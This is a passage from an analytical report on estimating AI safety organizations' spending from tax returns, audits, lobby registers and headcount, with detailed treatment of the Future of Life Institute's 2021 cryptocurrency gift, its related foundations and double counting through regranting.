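The American entries are consistent with counts from Candid, which collects nonprofit data. *Who funds your nonprofit?* (Uchida, 2026) reports that Candid receives nearly 700,000 returns for a typical year. By January 2026 it had about 600,000 for 2024 and just under 100,000 for 2025. The early 2025 returns must have come mainly from organizations whose fiscal years ended before December, because a charity could hardly have closed its books for calendar 2025 and filed by then. Returns arrived much more slowly during the pandemic. *Where are the 2019 (and 2020) 990s?* (Koob, 2021) reports 348,330 returns for 2019 by April 2021, about half of what Candid expected.

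Uchida warns that the IRS can take up to two years to publish a return, so a few from 2024 may still be missing. But a gap in one database is weak evidence that the IRS hasn't published the return. Siviq's series for MIRI skips 2023, while ProPublica has that year's figures. Counting 2023 as a year without spending would remove $6.9 million from the total.

### Fiscal years that don't end in December

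An organization whose year ends in June reports half of each calendar year in one filing and half in the next. If it spends evenly, an estimator can combine the two in proportion to the months each one covers:

Calendar year spending = (m ÷ 12) × the fiscal year ending in that calendar year + ((12 − m) ÷ 12) × the next fiscal year

Here m is the number of the month in which the fiscal year ends (6 for June, 9 for September). Effective Ventures, whose fiscal year ends in June, spent £25.17 million on its own work in fiscal 2024 and £16.26 million in fiscal 2025. Adding half of each year's spending gives £20.7 million for calendar 2024. The calendar 2025 figure requires the accounts to June 2026, which are due at Companies House by 31 March 2027.

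The assumption of even spending fails when a project leaves partway through the year. GovAI's fund at Effective Ventures spent £2.45 million in fiscal 2024 and £1.40 million in fiscal 2025, but GovAI left on 15 November 2024, so all of the £1.40 million belongs in calendar 2024.

| £ million, GovAI's fund | Calendar 2024 | July to December 2024 share of fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting both years evenly | 1.92 | 0.70 |
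| Using the date GovAI left | 2.62 | 1.40 |

The even split would also put £0.70 million in the first half of 2025, when GovAI was already spending through its own entities.

The faster spending grows, the more it matters to adjust figures from organizations whose fiscal year ends in June. Their fiscal 2025 figures are centered on 1 January 2025, six months before the middle of the calendar year. Using them unadjusted for calendar 2025 understates that year's spending by about 11 percent if spending grows by 25 percent a year, and by about 29 percent if it doubles every year.

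The year labels on American tax returns can cause dating errors of a full year. The IRS numbers each form by the year in which the fiscal year begins, so a charity whose fiscal year ends in June uses the 2024 form for the year to June 2025. ProPublica labels the same return 2025, because it uses the year in which the fiscal year ends. Taking the year from the form for some organizations and from ProPublica for others would put identical periods in different columns.

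### Faster sources

Several kinds of document can provide figures for a year before the tax returns are available. The times below are counted from the end of the fiscal year. Those marked with an asterisk are approximate because they are based on the month in which the organization uploaded the document to its website.

| Source | Example | Time after year end |
|---|---|---|
| Fundraising post | Epoch, 2025 | 16 days |
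| Audited accounts | MIRI, 2024 and 2025 | 5 and 6½ months |
| Return posted by the organization | MIRI, 2024 | 10 to 11 months* |
| Audited accounts | Foresight Institute, 2024 | 14 to 15 months* |
| Annual report | Future of Life Institute, 2024 | 16 to 17 months* |

Audits are usually the best of these, because an outside accountant has checked the figures and the expenses are close to those on the return. MIRI's auditors signed their report for 2024 on 4 June 2025 and their report for 2025 on 15 July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025 came out in June 2026 and is in the German parliament's lobby register, which is worth checking for any group that lobbies in Germany. But many small organizations have no audit, and some audits come out late. The Foresight Institute (2026), which supports work on nanotechnology, longevity and AI, seems to have posted its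 2024 accounts in March 2026, when its return should already have been public.

Getting a return directly from the charity avoids only the processing time at the IRS and the databases. Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Form 990* (2025), the return for 2024, was posted around the November deadline. That is also the time to ask other charities for theirs. Few organizations send their returns directly to the databases. In 2022 the head of Charity Navigator, which rates charities, put the number in the hundreds.

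Annual reports often come out no earlier than returns. Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2024 Annual Report* (2026) seems to have come out in May 2026, six months after the last deadline for the 2024 return. Annual reports are more useful for learning what an organization did than for getting early spending figures.

Fundraising posts are the quickest source, but organizations write them to attract donations. On 16 January 2026, Epoch AI (2026) announced that it had raised $10.3 million in 2025, 40 percent more than in 2024, and spent $5 million, 70 percent more, and asked for another $3 million. The amount raised combines gifts with fees from clients, so it can't be used as a measure of contributions. The spending figure is rounded and unaudited, but much more reliable than a guess. The 70 percent increase implies that Epoch spent about $2.9 million in 2024, when most of its money was still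 reported in Rethink Priorities' return.

Accounts for a charity's first years sometimes have to be dated from clues in the text. The latest event they report gives the earliest date anyone could have read them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2024), for example, names a chair who served until 14 May 2025, so the British charity can't have finished its 2024 accounts before then.

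### Projecting the missing years

Once the faster sources run out, the estimator has to project, usually by multiplying the last known figure by one plus the annual growth rate, once for each missing year. For two missing years at 25 percent growth, the multiplier is 1.25 × 1.25, or 1.56. At 100 percent growth, it is 4.

| Yearly growth | One missing year | Two missing years | Three missing years |
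|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.95 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 2.25 | 3.38 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 |

ARC, METR, the Center for AI Safety and its action fund spent $22.3 million on their own work in 2024. Projecting that to 2026 gives $34.8 million at 25 percent annual growth and $89.2 million at 100 percent. The difference between these projections is more than twice the amount in the filings, so nearly all of the disagreement between two such estimates would come from the growth rate.

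Filling in one missing year helps a great deal. An estimator can take the organizations that have figures for both 2024 and 2025, calculate their combined growth, and apply it to the rest. MIRI's expenses rose from $6.5 million to $7.7 million and Epoch's from about $2.9 million to $5 million, a combined increase of 35 percent. At that rate, the four organizations above would have spent $30.1 million in 2025. Applying the same two growth rates as before to that figure gives between $37.6 million and $60.2 million for 2026.

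Two organizations are too few for a real estimate, and adding more wouldn't remove the bias, because groups that publish early are often raising money to expand, while shrinking groups may publish nothing until they have to. The method also leaves out organizations that started after 2024, so it is worth adding new ones separately and checking whether any old ones have closed.

The choice of growth rate matters more than usual for 2026 because large funders plan to give far more than they did in 2025. Growth up to 2024 is a poor guide to the effect of that money. But applying the funders' growth rate to recipients would overstate their 2026 spending, since much of the money they receive late in the year will pay for later work.

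### When Epoch's grants will appear

The grants Epoch AI is awarded in a year can be much larger than its spending that year. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists awards from Coefficient Giving of $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. Including smaller grants for particular projects, Coefficient Giving's total for Epoch rose from $8.6 million in 2025 to $26.1 million in 2026. If Epoch's spending grew by 70 percent again, it would reach $8.5 million in 2026, about a third of that year's awards.

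| Award | Fiscal year | Final filing deadline | Likely to be public |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8.5 million, April 2025 | 2025 | 16 November 2026 | January to March 2027 |
| $22.7 million, October 2026 | 2026 | 15 November 2027 | January to March 2028 |

These dates assume that Epoch uses the full extension, as it did for 2024. The first grant would appear in a public filing 21 to 23 months after the award, and the second after 15 to 17 months, because it was awarded closer to the end of the fiscal year. Epoch's spending in 2027, the first full year that the larger grant could support, would not be public until early 2029.

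Siviq's *Epoch Artificial Intelligence Inc* reproduces Epoch's first return, for 2024, which uses the cash method. Epoch's returns may therefore show each grant in installments. Switching to the accrual method can also distort the figures. When MIRI switched in 2014, it had to spread an adjustment of $663,840 over four years, and its 2015 return lists $165,960 of that as a change in net assets, separate from revenue.

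That first return is also a poor starting point for a projection. It is a short-form return showing only $180,010 in revenue and $84,231 in expenses, because Epoch didn't leave Rethink Priorities until early 2025. Doubling those expenses would give $168,462 for 2025, but Epoch spent about $5 million that year. The $2.9 million implied by Epoch's own post is the right base for 2024.

Award dates also need checking. Epoch dates an earlier grant of $4,132,488 to April 2024, while Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* dates a two-year grant of the same amount to February 2025. Epoch's fundraising total supports the earlier date. The other grants with published amounts that Epoch lists for 2025 add up to about $10.0 million, close to the $10.3 million it reported raising. Adding the disputed grant would bring them to $14.1 million. An estimator who used Good Ventures' date would show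 no general support from this funder in 2024 and about $12.6 million in 2025. Epoch's dates would give about $4.1 million in 2024 and roughly twice that in 2025.

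## Removing money that is counted twice: regranting and the Future of Life Institute

An estimator can't simply add up the dated figures, because AI safety organizations also give each other money. Regranters, for example, raise donations and pass most of them on as new grants. Using each organization's own spending avoids counting this money twice, but it can miss work by recipients outside the sum. The rule for the whole field is therefore narrower:

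Field spending = the sum, over all organizations, of (expenses − grants to other organizations in the sum)

Suppose a foundation receives $10 million. It spends $1 million on its own staff, grants $4 million to a laboratory and $2 million to a regranter, and keeps $3 million. The regranter spends $0.2 million on its own costs, gives $0.3 million to individual researchers, and grants $1.5 million to the same laboratory. The laboratory spends everything it receives.

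| $ million | Foundation | Regranter | Laboratory | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions | 10.0 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 17.5 |
| Expenses | 7.0 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 14.5 |
| Grants to the other two | 6.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Expenses minus those grants | 1.0 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 7.0 |

The correct total must be $7.0 million, because the donor gave $10 million and the foundation still has $3 million of it. Adding up the organizations' expenses gives more than twice as much. The $1.5 million that passed through the regranter is counted three times, once in each organization's expenses.

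The amount to subtract is the one in the grantor's accounts, even if the recipient records a different amount that year. If the foundation recorded the full $4 million at once but the laboratory, using the cash method, recorded only the $2 million it had received, subtracting the laboratory's figure would leave the other $2 million in the foundation's spending. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) records an unconditional grant as an expense when it promises the money, according to the notes to its 2025 accounts, so its expenses can include money that recipients haven't received yet.

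### Which grants to subtract

| Recipient | Treatment |
|---|---|
| An organization in the sum | Subtract the grant, because the recipient reports the spending |
| An individual | Keep it, because nobody else will report it |
| An organization outside the sum, for AI safety work | Keep it, though the work may happen in a later year |
| An organization outside the sum, for other work | Subtract it |
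| A related organization that still holds the money | Subtract it, and add the related organization to the sum |
| A donor-advised fund, a charitable account whose donor recommends the grants | Subtract it, and list the money as held |

Money that a related organization receives counts toward the total only when the organization spends it. If the organization's later tax returns aren't available, the estimator should list the money separately as held rather than guess that some of it has paid for work.

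The organization that receives a payment isn't always the one that uses it. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute* lists a grant of $2,470,096 to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation for several projects, including Encode, which works on AI policy, and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. An estimator who looked only at the payee would keep the grant in the total because the community foundation isn't one of the organizations being summed. If Encode is one of them, its share would be counted twice.

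FLI also gave $161,865 to Good Ventures Foundation for a fellowship program in machine learning, so anyone estimating spending should check the grants funders receive as well as the grants they make.

### FLI's cryptocurrency windfall in 2021

FLI was a small organization until 2021. Its contributions never exceeded $3.3 million a year from 2014 to 2020, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*. FLI recorded contributions of $2.1 million, $3.3 million, $2.3 million and $2.7 million from 2015 to 2018, so it probably recorded Elon Musk's $10 million gift in installments.

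In 2021 contributions to FLI jumped to $670.5 million. Most of this was Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin had received and then donated. FLI then lost $123.6 million on asset sales, which reduced its revenue to $549.5 million. FLI raised nearly $500 million from the tokens, according to TodayOnChain's *Vitalik Buterin questions political pivot by AI safety group*, a summary of a news report. Buterin had expected it to raise $10 million to $25 million because the market for the tokens was so thin.

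The returns are consistent with that figure. Contributions minus the 2021 losses on sales come to $547.0 million, or $457.0 million after also subtracting the 2022 losses, some of which may have been on other investments. None of these figures measures spending. FLI's expenses in 2021 were $16.1 million, and it ended the year with $537.1 million in net assets.

Most of the $16.1 million was also grants. Kindora lists $10 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, $3.25 million to the Improve the News Foundation, and $120,000 to The Future Society, an AI governance group. Kindora dates all three grants to 2024, but they belong in 2021. Its list has 24 grants in total, which matches the count in Grantable's *Future of Life Institute* of three grants in 2021, five in 2022, four in 2023 and 12 in 2024. These three grants total $13.37 million, and Intellispect's *Future Of Life Institute*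 shows a total of $13.9 million for 2019 to 2021.

Subtracting the listed grants leaves $2.7 million for the institute's own spending in 2021. This may be slightly too high, because the list leaves out grants to foreign organizations.

### Where the 2022 grants went

The Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) expenses rose to $379.0 million in 2022, 17 times what ARC, METR, the Center for AI Safety and its action fund spent on their own work in 2024. FLI's *Statements of Financial Position* shows that $372.7 million of the 2022 expenses was grants, which leaves $6.3 million for FLI's own spending.

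The Future of Life Institute's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) mentions a major restructuring that year. FLI used grants to set up two related organizations, the Lightcone Foundation and the Future of Life Foundation. The Lightcone Foundation (EIN 92-0636259) is separate from Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong, so matching filings by EIN avoids confusing the two.

| Destination of FLI's 2022 grants | $ million | What happened by the end of 2022 |
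|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Foundation | 162.6 | Held $147.7 million and put $10 million in a donor-advised fund |
| Future of Life Foundation | 25.0 | Held all of it |
| Three other American organizations | At most 7.5 | Unknown |
| Recipients not on the list of American grants | At least 177.6 | Unknown |

The figures for the Lightcone Foundation come from its first return, which Siviq reproduces. The foundation received $162,587,667, including $112.6 million in publicly traded securities. It earned $0.8 million, lost $5.6 million on investments it hadn't sold, and had no employees. Its only grant went to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which holds the donor-advised fund.

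Siviq's copy of the Future of Life Foundation's first return shows $25,025,000 in contributions and no expenses. The foundation explained that it had just formed and would use the money for research and operations starting in 2023. Together, the two foundations ended 2022 with $172.7 million of the $187.6 million FLI had given them, and neither had spent anything on its own work.

A search for gifts from related organizations can miss a transfer. The Lightcone Foundation reported FLI's grant on the line for such gifts, but the Future of Life Foundation reported its grant on the line for all other contributions. On Schedule R, the Future of Life Foundation named FLI as a related organization but answered "no" to the question about gifts from related organizations. However, FLI's own grant list identifies the $25,025,000 as a grant to a related organization.

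Nearly half of the $372.7 million is still unaccounted for. The three other American grants together can't have exceeded $7.5 million, the sum of the three largest remaining grants on Kindora's list. Since Kindora's list and Grantable's counts agree on the number of grants, the missing money probably isn't on Schedule I. It most likely went to one or more foreign recipients, which Schedule I leaves out and Schedule F doesn't name.

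FLI's website can't fill the gap, because its *2022 Grants* page highlights only some of that year's institutional grants. An estimator should list at least $177.6 million as untraced, since it is unclear whether the money was spent or held.

Adding up the officer pay listed in different returns can also count money twice, though on a smaller scale. FLI paid three of its officers a total of $949,392 in 2022. The Lightcone Foundation's return lists the same three people and the same amounts as pay from a related organization, although the foundation paid no salaries.

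### The missing $61 million

FLI's revenue and expenses don't explain the whole fall in its net assets in 2022.

| | $ |
|---|---|
| Net assets at the start of 2022 | 537,063,467 |
| Revenue | −85,626,657 |
| Expenses | −379,048,482 |
| Expected net assets | 72,388,328 |
| Reported net assets | 11,577,504 |
| Unexplained fall | 60,810,824 |

Revenue was negative because FLI lost $90.0 million on asset sales and received only $21,898 in contributions. FLI's return, like MIRI's, leaves out unrealized losses. FLI's financial statements include them and show investment losses of $150.8 million, which is $60,820,254 more than the loss in the return. This difference is $9,430 larger than the unexplained fall. Expenses in the return and the statements differ by the same $9,430, to within a dollar.

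FLI had only $11.4 million in investments left at the end of 2022, so much of the unrealized loss was probably on assets that it gave away during the year, most likely the securities it gave to the Lightcone Foundation. The $61 million loss helps explain what happened to Buterin's gift, but an estimate of AI safety spending should exclude it because it was a fall in the value of FLI's assets.

### Money that came back to FLI

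FLI now depends on contributions from the foundation it created, the Lightcone Foundation. Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* lists grants to FLI of $4.25 million and $21.05 million. It dates both 2026, but the amounts fit the contributions FLI received in 2023 ($4.87 million) and 2024 ($21.14 million). In 2025 the foundation gave FLI another $45.2 million, all but $36,821 of the contributions FLI received that year.

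The 2024 match is especially close. Subtracting $21.05 million from FLI's contributions leaves $86,620, and Future of Life Institute's *Finances* lists $85,000 in income from individual and new donors. FLI says the rest of its 2024 spending came from its endowment, but its own net assets were only $1.2 million at the start of that year. Most of what it calls its endowment is on the Lightcone Foundation's balance sheet.

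A dollar from Buterin could therefore appear as a contribution to FLI in 2021, to the Lightcone Foundation in 2022, to FLI again in 2024, and then to a research group. Adding up contributions would count that dollar four times. Adding up expenses would also count it four times, because FLI would grant it twice, the Lightcone Foundation would grant it once, and the research group would spend it. Under the rule for field spending, the dollar counts only when the research group spends it.

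The Lightcone Foundation made about $46.0 million in grants in 2023 and 2024:

| Recipient | $ million |
|---|---|
| FLI | 25.3 |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | 10.8 |
| Improve the News Foundation | 8.0 |
| Beneficial AI Foundation | 1.9 |
| Civil Liberties Foundation | 0.04 |

Despite these grants, its assets grew to $174.4 million, apparently by the end of 2024. FLI had given it another $6.5 million, almost certainly in 2023. The remaining increase implies about $66 million in investment gains or gifts from other donors. Subtracting the $45.2 million it gave FLI in 2025 leaves about $129 million, before counting that year's investment results and any other grants.

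FLI spent $36.7 million on its own work from 2023 to 2025, some of it from the $11.6 million it had kept. The three organizations' available accounts don't clearly show any other spending on their own work since the restructuring. The Future of Life Foundation has probably spent part of its $25 million. It owed FLI $959,308 at the end of 2025 for payroll and other shared costs, but that balance doesn't show how much it spent in total.

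Secondary databases can overstate grants between organizations. Longterm Wiki's *Future Of Life Foundation* records grants from FLI of $15.7 million in 2023 and $18.1 million in 2024. Each figure exceeds FLI's total grants for that year, so neither can be right.

### FLI's own spending from 2023 to 2025

FLI's earlier statements show $9.86 million in grants for 2023, while its *2024 FLI Audited Financials* shows $9.20 million for that year. The later audit also shows more spending on other programs, by almost exactly the same amount, so FLI evidently reclassified about $0.66 million. Subtracting the later grants figure leaves $7.1 million as FLI's own spending, compared with $6.5 million using the earlier one. The later audit is the better choice because its 2023 and 2024 figures are more likely to use the same categories.

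In 2024 FLI spent $17.4 million, including $7.3 million in grants, which leaves $10.1 million as its own spending. FLI's website puts grants at 49 percent of spending, rather than the 42 percent these figures give. The website figures are approximate and unaudited, and they may include awards that the auditors placed under other programs. Using them would lower the estimate of FLI's own spending by more than $1 million.

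The 2025 accounts show $46.2 million in expenses, including $26.7 million in grants to charitable organizations, so the institute's own spending nearly doubled to $19.5 million. The largest costs were $5.8 million for marketing and communications, $5.0 million for payroll and $4.4 million for legal and professional services. Another $2.0 million went to contracts and awards. If any of that went to organizations already in the sum, that part should be subtracted too.

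It is too early to know how much of the $26.7 million in grants to add back. Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* highlights only some institutional grants and refers readers to separate pages for many others. Until FLI's 2025 return is public, FLI's contribution to the field's total could be anywhere from $19.5 million to $46.2 million. The low figure is right if every grant went to an organization already counted in the total or to work on other subjects, and the high figure is right if every grant paid for AI safety work not already counted.

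The recipients for 2022 to 2024 are easier to sort. Apart from grants to the two related foundations, Kindora lists $12.9 million in FLI grants, of which $5.05 million went to the Improve the News Foundation and $1.3 million to conserving biodiversity. Only $2.8 million, plus part of the grant for Encode, Tarbell and other projects, had a stated purpose that was plainly about AI. That $2.8 million includes $365,000 for BERI, which is already in the sum. Adding back the other $2.5 million would raise FLI's contribution for those three years from $23.6 million to $26.1 million.

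The estimate should also count only the AI share of FLI's own spending, because FLI works on nuclear weapons and biotechnology too. The figures below include spending on all of its work.

### Three totals for the same five years

| $ million | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 549.5 | −85.6 | 4.7 | 21.3 | 45.4 | 535.3 |
| Expenses | 16.1 | 379.0 | 16.3 | 17.4 | 46.2 | 475.0 |
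| Own spending | 2.7 | 6.3 | 7.1 | 10.1 | 19.5 | 45.8 |

The totals come from unrounded figures. FLI's work grew throughout these years, although its reported revenue was huge in 2021, collapsed in 2022, and then recovered. Nearly all of the recovery was money from a foundation that FLI itself had set up, rather than from returning donors. Including the 2022 figure in a total for the whole field would cancel out $85.6 million of other organizations' revenue.

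The expenses row peaks in 2022 and then falls 96 percent. Someone who added it to other organizations' expenses could conclude that AI safety spending rose sharply in 2022 and collapsed the next year, although FLI's own spending rose in both years. The row's five-year total is also more than ten times FLI's own spending.

A total for the field should use the row for FLI's own spending, which rose about sevenfold between 2021 and 2025. FLI also granted $429.3 million to other organizations over those five years, so that row alone could make it look like a medium-sized organization with little influence over other groups' budgets. The foundation that now finances FLI still had well over $100 million after its 2025 grant to FLI, unless the foundation made other large grants or lost heavily on its investments.

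## Covering organizations that publish no comparable accounts

FLI's money was hard to trace, but FLI at least files a return. Many groups that work on AI safety publish no similar accounts, because they are in a country with weaker disclosure rules, belong to a university, or are companies. An estimator can find some of their spending in other records but has to estimate the rest from headcount.

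### Nonprofits outside the United States and Britain

| Country | What a nonprofit must publish | Is spending readable? | An organization to look up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Registered charities: form T3010, in the tax agency's charity listing | Yes, for charities | LawZero |
| Germany | Nonprofit companies: accounts in the company register, often only a balance sheet. Associations: nothing | Rarely, except through the lobby register | KIRA |
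| France | Associations with more than €153,000 a year in public grants or tax-deductible gifts: full accounts in the official journal | Yes, above the threshold | CeSIA |
| Netherlands | Organizations with public-benefit tax status: a summary of income and spending, on their own websites | Yes, for those with the status | PauseAI |
| Switzerland | Generally nothing. Foundations send accounts to a supervisor that doesn't publish them | Only in voluntary reports | Simon Institute for Longterm Governance |
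| Australia | Registered charities: a yearly statement in the national charity register, plus a financial report unless they are small | Yes | Good Ancestors |
| China | Registered charities: annual reports on a government platform. Companies can keep their figures private | Seldom | Concordia AI |

In several of these countries, the duty to publish accounts depends on tax status, so a nonprofit may not have published any. Canadian tax law, for example, separates registered charities from other non-profit organizations (Council on Foundations, 2021). A charity's return includes the T3010 form, its financial statements and, where they apply, schedules on pay and on activities abroad, according to the Canada Revenue Agency's *Completing Form T3010 Registered Charity Information Return*. According to Mondaq's *T3010 filing goes digital*, the return is due six months after the fiscal year ends.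 This is earlier than the extended American deadline.

Canada has about 86,000 registered charities, according to *Blumbergs' Snapshot of the Charity Sector in Atlantic Canada 2023* (Blumberg and Pasha, 2025). An estimator should check whether LawZero, the research nonprofit the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal, is one of them. If it isn't, the estimator will have to get its spending figures from its own reports or from its funders.

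### Accounts in the Berlin lobby register

Germany's company register, like Britain's, often has only a balance sheet for a small nonprofit. But a group that regularly lobbies the German parliament or government must also join the parliament's lobby register. The *Lobbyregistergesetz* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2021) requires each registered organization to report its total gifts in steps of €10,000, attach its annual accounts, and name every donor who gave more than €10,000 and more than 10 percent of the total. The update is due six months after the fiscal year ends, though an organization whose latest accounts aren't ready can attach the previous year's.

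KIRA, a Berlin think tank on AI policy, shows how useful this can be. KIRA's *Jahresabschluss zum 31. Dezember 2024* (2025) includes a full income statement:

| KIRA, 2024 | € |
|---|---|
| Donations | 147,500 |
| Staff costs | −90,362 |
| Depreciation | −1,603 |
| Other costs | −50,797 |
| Surplus | 4,737 |

KIRA therefore spent €142,763 in 2024, or about $154,000 at that year's average exchange rate. More than half of the "other costs" went on travel. A tax adviser prepared the accounts from KIRA's records without auditing them and finished on 1 December 2025, eleven months after the year ended. The 2023 accounts cover only the period from 15 March, when KIRA spent €35,247. Spending therefore roughly tripled at a yearly rate, although the 2024 total is four times the 2023 total.

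KIRA's entry for 2025 lists donations but does not yet include accounts. Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026) puts the gifts it received at between €170,001 and €180,000, mostly from the GTR Foundation, and its lobbying costs at between €110,001 and €120,000. KIRA also had €60,425 in net assets at the start of the year. If gifts were its only income and it didn't go into debt, it spent between €110,000 and €240,000. That range is wide for KIRA but would hardly affect a total for the field.

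The register also covers foreign groups that lobby in Berlin, and it can reveal transfers that their home registers don't show. ControlAI's American arm received between €110,001 and €120,000 in gifts from February to December 2025, according to Lobbyregister (2026). The only named donor is Secure Future Research, ControlAI's British company, whose gift falls in the same range. An estimator who adds up the two organizations' expenses should subtract that gift to avoid counting it twice.

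Amounts reported in euros need careful conversion when the organization keeps its books in dollars. In FLI's entry, Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026) lists a gift of about €38.5 million from the Lightcone Foundation in 2025. FLI's accounts record it as $45.2 million, which implies a rate of about $1.175 to the euro. Converting the euro figure back at the 2025 average rate of about $1.13 would understate the gift by $1.7 million.

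Older entries are less complete. FLI's July 2023 entry carries the label "information partly refused" in Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2023). Germany has since tightened the law so that organizations can no longer withhold financial details, according to IWW's *Verschärfung des Lobbyregistergesetzes*, a guide for nonprofits. The register removes old versions from public view after 18 months, so anyone building a series should save a copy each year.

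The European Union's lobbying register is less useful for this purpose. Nonprofits are asked for their total budget and main funders, but the most prominent figure is usually the cost of lobbying EU institutions. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Lobbying Spend* quotes a figure of €446,619 for 2024 from FLI's entry, including salaries and a consultancy. That is about 3 percent of FLI's total spending that year.

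### What American returns disclose about foreign recipients

American funders' tax returns can fill some of the gaps for organizations abroad, depending on which form the funder files. A public charity's Schedule F doesn't name foreign recipients, but a private foundation's 990-PF lists every recipient, including those abroad, with the purpose and amount of each grant. It also lists grants approved for future payment separately from those paid during the year.

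The 990-PF sometimes shows spending too. When a private foundation funds a foreign group without establishing that the group is equivalent to an American public charity, the foundation must monitor how the group uses the money. It must also state on its return how much of it the group has spent, based on the group's latest report. For a small foreign group with one large American funder, this may be the closest thing to public accounts.

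A donor's filing doesn't identify the final recipient if the donor gives through an intermediary. Suppose a foundation pays $2 million into a donor-advised fund at a community foundation, which sends the money to a research group in Switzerland. The donor's 990-PF would list the community foundation, and the community foundation's Schedule F would show only a $2 million grant to Europe.

### University centres

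A university reports the spending of all its departments together, so its accounts don't show what a single research centre spends. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, is a good test of other ways to estimate that spending because one funder has given it most of its known support. Open Philanthropy awarded it about $5.6 million in 2016 and $11.4 million in 2021, each for five years.

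| Record | What it shows about CHAI | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Funders' grant lists and returns | Large grants, with dates and amounts | When CHAI spent the money, and smaller donors |
| Government and university award databases | Research awards, usually by lead researcher | Many private gifts |
| CHAI's own reports | Researchers and publications | Costs |
| BERI's returns | Some staff and services that BERI paid for | How much of BERI's spending was for CHAI |

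Open Philanthropy's grants to CHAI come to $1.1 million a year from 2016 and $2.3 million a year from 2021 if they are spread evenly. The even split is a guess. It is probably too high for the first year of each grant because, as Farquhar also assumed, universities are slow to start spending. But $2.3 million is a reasonable minimum for CHAI's annual spending in the middle of the second grant.

An estimator can raise this minimum by searching award databases for CHAI's professors as well as for the centre. Many awards go to professors who also do unrelated work, so an award should count only if its title and abstract show that it was for AI safety. The total should include the part of many grants that the university keeps for buildings and administration, because a nonprofit's expenses would also include rent and accounting. If BERI is already in the sum, the total should exclude the services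 it paid for, to avoid counting them twice.

Government databases can also lead to double counting. The US National Science Foundation planned to award $20 million for research on safe AI systems over 2023 and 2024, but $5 million of this came from Open Philanthropy. Adding the full $20 million to Open Philanthropy's grants would count that $5 million twice.

Some centres work mostly on other subjects. The 2025 count of AI safety staff lists 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, which also studies AI ethics and the humanities. One of its researchers thought perhaps a quarter of them worked on the risks of advanced AI. Counting the centre's whole budget could therefore overstate its AI safety spending by a factor of four.

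### Companies and public benefit corporations

AI companies employ many of the best-known safety researchers, so an estimate that leaves out companies can misrepresent the field. If ten researchers leave a nonprofit for Anthropic, a total that covers only nonprofits will fall, even though the same people may be doing the same work. Some companies also take grants, which funders include in their totals, so a recipient-side estimate without companies will be lower than the funders' total.

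One argument against including these companies is that outsiders can't check their safety spending figures, or even say what the figures should cover. Research that makes a model harder to trick into giving dangerous advice also makes it a better product, so one company might count that work as safety and another as engineering. Another argument is that investors' money and donations are relevant to different questions, since a foundation deciding whether the field needs more grants can't redirect a company's research budget.

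The best solution is to report two separate lines. The main total should include grants to companies, because donors intended them for safety work, and the estimator can spread each grant over its term. The second line should give a range for work that companies fund from investment or sales. A private foundation must monitor its grants to companies too, so its 990-PF may show how much of the grant money a company has spent. Foundations can also make charitable investments in companies, but these shouldn't count as grants because the foundation may get the money back.

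Apollo Research, now a public benefit corporation, may need both lines. If it is still spending old grants, only the work those grants fund should stay in the main total.

The nonprofits' figures already include some company money. In late 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for outside safety research, and an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a $10 million fund. The recipients report that money when they spend it, so a separate line for companies' own spending has to exclude these grants to avoid counting them twice.

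### Headcount times cost per person

When no record shows an organization's spending, the fallback is to estimate it by multiplying the number of staff by an average salary, and then by a factor that covers other costs, such as benefits, rent, travel and computing. The common rule of thumb is a factor of two, based on older returns in which MIRI's total expenses were 1.6 times its wages and Redwood Research's were 3.3 times. For the safety teams of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the startup Conjecture, this method gave an estimate of $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

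The gap between the two organizations is even wider in their 2024 returns. The figures for MIRI, METR and Redwood Research Group Inc come from ProPublica.

| 2024 | Pay, $ | Expenses, $ | Expenses ÷ pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 4,306,304 | 6,508,701 | 1.5 |
| METR | 4,080,637 | 8,234,524 | 2.0 |
| Redwood Research | 742,219 | 2,922,498 | 3.9 |

MIRI's ratio was between 1.5 and 1.7 in every year from 2021 to 2024. KIRA's was 1.7 in its 2024 accounts. Redwood's ranged from 2.5 to 3.9, and its latest figure reflects how Redwood paid people more than what a researcher costs.

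Redwood reported $606,075 in executive pay for 2024, exactly the combined pay and benefits of Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris (listed under his legal first name, Michael). It reported $136,144 for all other salaries, less than the $141,452 the return lists for a third researcher, who left in July. Redwood evidently paid the rest of its team in some other way, perhaps as contractors. The 2025 staff count lists ten people at Redwood. Adding the other seven at an assumed $150,000 each would lower its ratio to 1.6, close to MIRI's.

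The ratio of 3.8 in 2023 probably has a different cause. Redwood had been running Constellation, a workspace that other AI safety groups also use, and ProPublica lists a head of Constellation operations among its best-paid staff in 2022. The cost of that space would raise Redwood's expenses without adding researchers to its payroll. Redwood's expenses then fell from $12.6 million to $2.9 million in a year, so the ratio in either year is weak evidence about a typical organization.

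### Applying the method to the 2025 staff count

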